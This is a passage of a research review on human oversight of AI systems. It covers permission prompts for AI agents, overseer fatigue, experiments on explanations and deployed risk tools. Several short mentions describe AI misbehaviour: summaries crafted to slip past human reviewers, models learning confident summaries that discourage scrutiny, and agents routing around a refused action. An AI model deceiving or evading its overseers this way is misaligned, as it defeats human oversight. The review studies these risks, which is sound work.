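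Warnings also take up the radiologist's attention. Fang and colleagues set thresholds for how much disagreement should trigger a closer look. When 30% of scans showed bleeding and the tool had reported bleeding, the warnings could improve accuracy by a relative 4.7%, with false alarms in 0.89% of cases. When only 5% of scans showed bleeding and the tool had reported no bleeding, the possible gain was 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4%. Both gains depend on radiologists correcting the errors they are warned about.

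The bank could look for errors the model made with high confidence by also sending its officers a random sample of the other 9,000 files. A sample of 200 would contain only about four errors, so correcting them would not reduce the total much, but sampling over several months would be enough to reveal a sudden rise in the error rate.

### What the overseer can change, and in how much time

According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an effective action is available at that moment. A radiologist can ignore the software's output, change the order in which she reads scans, ask for a second opinion or alert the surgeons. She can't retrain the model, so if it keeps making the same mistake, she needs a way to report this to people who can suspend it.

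The time available to check a system's output varies widely between tasks. A radiologist can usually look at a scan again, though emergencies and interruptions limit how often. An air traffic controller, another of the framework's examples, can't pause an aircraft while working out why the software proposed a new route.

Builders can check in advance whether reviewers will have enough time. If the bank receives 10,000 applications a week and defers 1,000 for human review, it needs 100 hours of review a week at six minutes per file. One officer with 30 hours available would have less than two minutes for each file.

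### Who checks the overseer

In the head-CT example, a senior radiologist audits the decisions of the radiologists who use the software. The bank can use its logs to audit its officers in a similar way. If the officers should have spent 100 hours on the deferred files and the logs record only 20, a manager knows something is wrong before any borrower defaults.

Adding overseers doesn't always improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for four areas. For software that scores recorded job interviews, listing everyone's duties showed that two overseers could each leave a problem to the other. The researchers also warn that organisations may blame an overseer for failures she had no real power to prevent.

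The template is good at exposing such gaps on paper, but Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether organisations that use it prevent more harm. They acknowledge that regulators still lack reliable ways to measure whether oversight works.

### Permission prompts, plans and logs for AI agents

AI agents make all these choices harder. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as email or a database. The bank might tell one to collect missing documents, update customers' records and send letters. A single file could then involve dozens of actions, some of them irreversible.

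The most common form of case-by-case oversight is the permission prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 pause for the user's approval while they run. Some let the user only allow or refuse an action. Others also let the user edit it first, or choose "always allow", which ends the interruptions but permanently widens what the agent may do. Because every product involves people in some way, the paper concludes that developers have found human participation more reliable than full automation. Developers may also like prompts because they are easy to build and make the user responsible.

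Most approval prompts display a single command, which can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

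A clear prompt about one action can still leave out the overall result. Suppose the bank forbids its agent to send customer data outside the company, but lets it save reports to a shared folder and email links to that folder. An officer who approved both actions could let the data out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a screen that restates what the user wanted and describes what the next action would do in combination with earlier ones. Compared with people given a log of the same evidence, people using the screen understood the situation better, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to establish how much the approval rates differed.

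An action log is more useful after a task, when an auditor needs to reconstruct what happened, because an overseer reading it during the task would often fall behind the agent. Summaries are quicker to read but can mislead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to get past human reviewers. The overseer therefore needs to be able to check a summary against the log.

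With plan review, the agent sets out its plan and a person approves it once before work begins. This reduces interruptions and makes it easier to question the overall aim. But the agent may depart from the plan, so the coding agent Devin adds a second review of the finished changes. Refusing one action may not be enough either, because agents then look for another way to do the same thing, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

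A builder can also make approval depend on the stakes. The bank's agent might read files freely and submit draft letters for approval in batches, but ask each time before it sends a refusal or deletes a record. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should indicate whether an action can be undone. Some coding agents approximate stakes-based approval by working freely in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asking only before they reach outside it. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but it works only if someone has set the sandbox's boundary correctly.

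Asking a reviewer to approve fewer actions can make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action is more likely to get through. The same problem arose in the deferral example, where sending the bank's officers 200 files worked better than sending 1,000 that they mostly skipped.

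### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent designs wear down the people who oversee them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept that someone has to watch agents at work, because developers can't test every possible sequence of actions and people who check only the final output miss errors. But this job usually falls to users, who are also trying to get their own work done. They have to follow the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences, which all change faster than they can read, and they start approving requests out of habit.

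An AI agent takes over the work that used to keep its human overseer in practice. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, and tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, that model may learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions.

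The argument draws on decades of research into automation, but much of the evidence about agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts. The slogan also combines two problems, fatigue and loss of skill. An officer who is tired after 200 files may recover overnight, but one who has let the model decide every ordinary application for two years may have lost the ability to judge them himself, which rest won't restore.

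Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both:

- **Deliberate friction:** the officer records his own decision before he sees the model's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change his mind. Experiments suggest that making people think first reduces overreliance.
- **Breaks and rotation:** officers take enforced breaks and move between tasks, or between working with and without AI.
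- **Skill upkeep:** officers regularly decide some files without the model.
- **Planted errors:** the bank mixes known mistakes into the files to see whether officers catch them.
- **Separate roles:** nobody reviews outputs whose approval benefits them, and the bank doesn't reward officers for the number of files they close.

Planted errors would quickly expose the officers who approved 80% of their files without reading them. Out of 50 planted errors, an officer who read every file and misjudged 10% would catch about 45, while an equally accurate officer who read only a fifth of the files would catch about nine. The bank would have to remove the planted files before sending any letters.

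These remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. An officer who knows that the bank times his reviews can leave a file open while he does something else. Friction also takes time. If writing down a first opinion adds two minutes per file, 1,000 files take another 33 hours. Users may also prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much.

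Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Their reply is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, and they propose some themselves, but they disagree with those who think these will solve the problem. Explanations take attention, which long sessions deplete, and no interface can change what an employer rewards. The deferral example supports their position, because a clearer explanation does not help with the 800 files that nobody opens.

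A third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that a model trained on people's approval would learn from the same tired reviewers. This point applies only to training that depends on human ratings, and a developer who could verify a model's behaviour independently could avoid the problem.

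Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which many agents interact. In that case, builders would have to set limits on the agents' actions before deployment.

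## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

An explanation should help the person in the loop notice when a model is wrong. To test whether it does, researchers give people AI advice on a series of cases, explain the advice to only some of the people, and compare the two groups' decisions. Explanations often lead people to accept more advice, including more wrong advice.

### Accepting more advice

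Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank's model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 applications and is right about 80. The officer makes the final decision. Because he has only two options, he decides correctly whenever he accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Right advice he accepts | Wrong advice he accepts | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% of 80 | 50% of 20 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
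| Explanation makes him more trusting | 90% of 80 | 80% of 20 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| Explanation makes him more selective | 90% of 80 | 50% of 20 | 72 + 10 = 82 |
| Model decides alone | all | all | 80 |

The trusting officer gains six points, although he now accepts 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10. The bank would make fewer mistakes without him. The selective officer comes closer to appropriate reliance, and he and the model together do better than the model alone.

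More generally, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice the officer rejects, and *w* the share of wrong advice he rejects. He improves on the model only if

*w* ÷ *r* > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

To be more accurate than a model that is right 80% of the time, an officer must reject wrong advice more than four times as often as right advice. The selective officer rejects 50% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, a ratio of five. If the bank buys a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. With the same habits, he would then make 88% of decisions correctly, seven percentage points fewer than the model alone.

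To show whether the explanation made the officer better at catching errors, researchers have to report his responses to right and wrong advice separately, as well as how well the model does alone. If they report only the rise from 70 to 76, the explanation looks useful even if it didn't help him do this.

### Explanations that persuade

Many early studies compared people who had explained advice only with people who had no advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight studies in which explained advice had seemed to improve decisions. In every one, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was advising. Three examples:

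| Task | People alone | People with explained advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% |

If the AI is much more accurate than the person, following its recommendations is a good strategy, and an experiment is unlikely to show that explanations help people find errors. Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the important words in a review or gave a short written argument for an answer.

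People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on every task. But explanations added no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With the bank's 80% model, for example, if the officer accepts right advice five percentage points more often, he makes four more correct decisions in every 100, but if he also accepts wrong advice 20 points more often, he makes four fewer.

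Bansal and colleagues also tried to make explanations less one-sided. In a pilot with 150 people, they highlighted the words supporting both answers. People followed wrong advice less often, presumably because they considered the alternative, but their overall accuracy was lower than when only the words for one answer were highlighted. In the main study, they explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure. That did not significantly improve accuracy either.

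### Transparent models and unusual apartments

A bank could avoid persuasive post-hoc explanations by showing its officers the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

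In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow the model more closely than other people did, even though it was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model than people who saw a black box.

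Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartments, and their later experiments support this. When participants had to estimate a price before they saw the model, those who saw a formula became better at correcting its mistakes. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment had an odd layout, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst on several measures, including the accuracy of their own estimates.

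In the invented comparison of the bank's two models, the officer corrected 45 of the rule list's errors but only 15 of the black box's. These experiments found the opposite effect, although the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. The experiments also suggest a simple remedy, which is to have software flag unusual files, whichever model the bank uses.

### Results from 106 experiments

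*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers and provided 370 comparisons.

Because the experiments used different measures, each result was converted to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means their average accuracy fell by 2.3 points. In the table, a positive *g* means people with AI did better than whatever the row compares them with.

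| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks that require choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks that require creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

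On average, people did better with AI advice than without it, but not as well as the better of the person or the AI working alone. The gain for creative tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 comparisons, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant.

The relative ability of people and AI made the biggest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and others in which AI systems that were all 73% accurate advised people on different tasks. People classified 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The suggested reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This judgement mattered because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the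 systems in the analysis.

Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence had a significant effect on either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays and more to dividing the work, so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was small and could easily be due to chance.

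The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies in which AI advice helped people were more likely to be published, which would exaggerate the average gain over people alone. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

### Advice from language models

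Most of those experiments used older AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked for the same effects in research on generative AI, including large language models, and found a similar pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

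Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured how well the AI performed alone. The other 91% cannot show whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI would have done alone.

This time, explanations were linked to larger gains over people alone. That doesn't show that explanations made people more selective, because the trusting officer also gains six points over his earlier score while catching fewer errors. *AutoAnalysis* reports no similar link between explanations and outperforming both people alone and AI alone. Dividing the work was linked to better results on both comparisons.

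These links come from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain them. AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they say larger independent checks are needed.

### Learning when the model is wrong

An officer can't learn which explanations to distrust if nobody tells him which decisions were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that in 64 of them, participants never learned the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had a single session with 30 cases and no practice.

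When people saw explanations but not the right answers, they did worse with the AI than the better of person or AI alone (*g* = −0.31). They did better on average when they saw both (*g* = 0.30), although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, telling people the right answers made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. This could be why the original analysis found no effect of explanations on average.

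The positive result comes from only 24 comparisons, and no study randomized which participants learned the right answers. The result is a good reason to run an experiment that does. If the effect is real, it is a problem for lenders, who may wait years to learn how a loan turned out and never learn how a refused one would have. A bank could still train its officers on old files with known outcomes before giving them new ones.

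Without such feedback, people can misjudge a model's accuracy even when it never changes. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a system's outputs in three rounds and estimated its accuracy after each. The system was right 80% of the time in every round, but the researchers told some participants that it was learning from their corrections.

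In one experiment, 107 people checked whether the system had found the faces in photographs, and their estimates fell from the first round to the third. In two others, with 144 and 94 people, the system classified textbook passages as history or computer science, and estimates rose. The researchers suspect that a missed face is an obvious mistake that people remember, whereas people gradually accept the system's reasons for classifying a text. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a guess.

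Honeycutt and colleagues also tested whether correcting a system makes people trust it less. They conclude that it does when there is an objectively right answer, but their evidence does not fully support this. People who redrew the boxes around faces thought the system had got worse over time, compared with people who only marked outputs as right or wrong. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. In the text experiments, giving feedback made no significant difference to any of these judgements.

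### Making people think first

People may also fail to catch errors because they don't examine the explanation. *Cognitive forcing* designs make it harder to accept advice without thinking, for instance by asking people for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that such designs significantly reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with showing only an explanation.

Participants tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. A bank that chooses software by asking its officers which version they prefer could therefore end up with the one that leads to more mistakes.

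People who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", gained more from cognitive forcing than others did. If the same is true of the bank's officers, the bank still needs another safeguard for those who don't enjoy such thinking, such as the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose.

### Doctors and patients

Loan officers and doctors know their field better than people recruited online to judge beer reviews, so they might get more from an explanation. The evidence from medicine is mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map.

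The last gain, about seven of the 875 readings, was not statistically significant. Some of it could come from looking again, because the surgeons saw the maps only after working without AI and then with its prediction. The maps may also have offered little help if they did not show what the network used.

The same review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. Another of those eight tested three kinds of explanation on 118 people who weren't medical experts, and counterfactual explanations scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The results on cognitive forcing suggest that better ratings don't guarantee better decisions.

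Some studies cannot distinguish better judgement from greater trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct. The trusting officer and the selective officer would both score 90% in such a test, because they differ only in how they handle wrong advice. The paper acknowledges this limit and calls for tests with different kinds of AI error.

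Researchers can also test whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons given for ten insulin recommendations, so that each factor appeared with the wrong contribution, without telling the doctors. This should lower confidence in the dose among doctors who read the reasons critically, but not among those who are reassured merely by having reasons.

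*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. In some cases, readers whose own judgement was wrong moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction that was also wrong. The explanation helped where the advice alone could not, apparently by making them reconsider the report.

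### Fairness and the parole experiment

An explanation might make decisions fairer even if it doesn't make them more accurate. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole. They based the candidates' profiles on the COMPAS data from Florida but altered them so that criminal records did not differ by race or sex.

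Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against one racial group. The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right half the time, and the charts showed randomly generated levels of bias.

Daish and colleagues measured unfairness for each participant as the absolute gap between groups, for instance in the percentage of Black and white candidates denied parole. They report that gaps by race and sex shrank significantly on most measures. But participants made only 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and gaps calculated from fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. With four Black and four white candidates, changing one decision changes the gap by 25 percentage points.

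The fourth row of the table shows the average gap for someone who ignores race completely and decides every case by tossing a coin.

| | Alone, 8 decisions | With recommendation, 16 decisions | With recommendation and chart, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Correct denials, as a share of all denials | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Racial gap in denials | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
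| Racial gap from tossing a coin | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Usability score | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The coin produces almost the same decline as the experiment. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand ruled out a significant effect of the number of decisions, but the close match makes it hard to credit the charts with the improvement. Giving every participant the same number of decisions in each part would show whether the charts helped.

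The rise in correct denials needs similar caution. Half the candidates went on to reoffend, so if participants made 60% of decisions correctly, more than half of all their denials combined must have been correct. The average across participants was 45%, which suggests that people with very few or no denials pulled it down. Such people are more common when everyone decides only eight cases.

The charts did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI, which was 58.9% without them and 56.6% with them. They made the system significantly harder to use.

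### What laboratory tasks leave out

Laboratory tasks usually contain many more errors than a good model would make. If a model is right 98% of the time, a set of 30 cases contains fewer than one mistake on average, so researchers need weaker models or specially chosen cases to study how people handle mistakes. An officer who sees one wrong recommendation in every 50 files may be less watchful than a participant who sees one in every five.

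Participants are also rarely held accountable for the outcome, and they leave after an hour or less. Their decisions can't show whether an officer would grow careless after six months, lose his skill at judging applications, or overrule the model if his manager counted how many files he closed. Only studies of deployed systems can show these effects.

Most experiments also treat every error as equally serious. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can make sense to keep a person in the loop even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent rare but very serious errors. The trusting officer makes 24 errors, while the model alone makes 20. Suppose two of the model's errors are large fraudulent loans that each cost as much as ten ordinary errors, and both are among the four he catches. The model's errors would then cost as much as 38 ordinary errors and his as much as 24, so the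 bank would be right to keep him.

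## What human oversight has done in deployed systems

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-protection hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of abuse or neglect. A high score meant that a child in the family was likely to end up in care or be the subject of another report. For a while, a software fault made some scores wrong, which allowed researchers to check whether professionals notice a model's mistakes when the decisions are real.

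### Hotline workers and wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child welfare workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. The workers knew what the caller had said and had time to search the county's records on the family. They saw a model's risk score, but not the reasons for it or any of the data behind it. They could usually disagree with the score freely, but if the model rated the risk of a child's removal at 18 or more, the software labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

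The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the model could miss parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. The county found enough need to open a case for more than half of the underrated families it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

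Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the 57% may have warranted investigation anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of all reports. Having to get a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged workers from declining to investigate, but the data can't show this because every mandatory label came with that requirement.

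An explanation listing the data behind each score might have helped someone spot the false zeros. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also think workers might have trusted the list and stopped searching the records themselves. The workers did have a separate way to check the facts, and years of practice in judging reports without a score. Nobody knows whether people hired after 2016 would have done as well.

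The workers also produced smaller racial disparities in the county's decisions than the tool alone would have, according to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

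The Allegheny data show that workers can resist a wrong score, but not whether the tool made children safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams could see the scores of only about half the families, chosen at random. Families reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children.

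Teams of about five people met each weekday morning. They read out the report, looked up the family's history and discussed the case until they all agreed on whether to investigate. About three quarters of the discussions took less than 15 minutes. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could, and they faced no professional consequences for ignoring it.

The model was a form of logistic regression, which people could in principle read, but it was a black box to the workers because nobody told them why a score was high or low. The developers and the county had agreed not to disclose which factors the final formula used. The workers did know that the model drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and took no account of the new allegation.

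Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. But they did choose better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

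Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Consistent with this, the teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events somewhat more often when the score was available. Nearly all the benefit came from cases in which the notes recorded some uncertainty. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder to think about the family's past.

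The main result, the 21% figure, is also less secure than it appears. Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not the index that combines them, and the result for that index has a *p*-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

They conclude that teams with the tool would outperform the tool alone. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for any families, so they had to estimate what would have happened if it had, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Estimated harm to children was slightly lower with the teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence on fairness is stronger. If the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool, with no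 sign that this would have protected them better.

### Overseers who almost never disagree

Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered their answers to a standard questionnaire, and the computer assigned a profile. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the labour ministry. Researchers working with the digital rights group Panoptykon attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective.

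Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. Staff rate the prisoner on up to 43 items, and the tool combines the ratings into a risk level that affects decisions about leave and parole. According to Spanish press reports in 2021, staff disagreed with the result about 3% of the time.

The model may usually be right, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove carelessness. But the Polish clerks could have corrected every mistake only if more than 99% of the profiles were right, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire about someone's prospects. The Catalan figure is harder to interpret because prison staff supply the ratings themselves. If they expect a misleading result, they can adjust a rating beforehand, and no override will appear in the records.

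### Judges who depart from risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released before trial. Reformers hoped the scores would lead judges to jail fewer people. According to research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, jail numbers fell much less than expected or not at all, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores.

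Judges' decisions to override a model's score have mostly not helped, even though judges can see and hear things that the model can't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked.

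Departures can also be unfair. In Kentucky, judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. The racial gap in jailing therefore grew after the scores were introduced. In Maryland, court staff sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, a fault similar to the one in Allegheny. In violent crime cases, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh.

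Judges may have done worse than the Colorado teams partly because bail hearings often last only a few minutes. Judges also face more pressure to jail defendants than to release them. The public may blame a judge if a released defendant commits a serious crime, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have stayed out of trouble.

This also makes judges hard to study. Researchers can see what released defendants did, but they must estimate what jailed ones would have done. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from differences in leniency between judges who handled similar cases. Other assumptions might change the exact share of judges who beat the algorithm.

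### Mammography: one radiologist or two

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could determine which mammograms need only one reader. For half of the women, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the examinations scored. Two radiologists read the other half's mammograms without AI.

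*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers each group's radiologists found. The most recent results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), include counts of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round.

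| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial showed that any increase in interval cancers with AI is very likely to be below 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

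Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table amount to only about 11 fewer interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Many of the additional tumours would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial covered only one round of screening, so it can't yet distinguish between these outcomes.

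In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, radiologists knew the AI's score from the start but first read the images without any marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then looked again with marks on the suspicious areas, each with its own score from 1 to 98. The software gave no reasons. Lång and colleagues assumed a rate of about 50 readings an hour, or 72 seconds each, rather than measuring how long each reading took.

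The radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the software's alarm was obviously false. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the software flagged 490 examinations this way. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have raised the clinic's total recalls by about a third. The safety analysis came too early to show whether any of the 301 women who were not recalled had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

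Lång and colleagues also deliberately used people's tendency to follow a machine. They expected low scores to lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms, and high scores to help them miss fewer cancers. The rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups, so they found no sign of harmful automation bias. They warn that it could still develop as radiologists come to trust the software.

The clinic had evidence that the software worked, but no explanations. In earlier studies of old mammograms, the same version had given 87–90% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection with AI had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. People who compare AI models to well-tested drugs favour this approach. The evidence covers one clinic, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.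 No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

### Colonoscopy: what happened without the AI

A doctor performing a colonoscopy looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Many trials have found that doctors detect more of them with software that marks possible growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who grow used to this help do worse without it.

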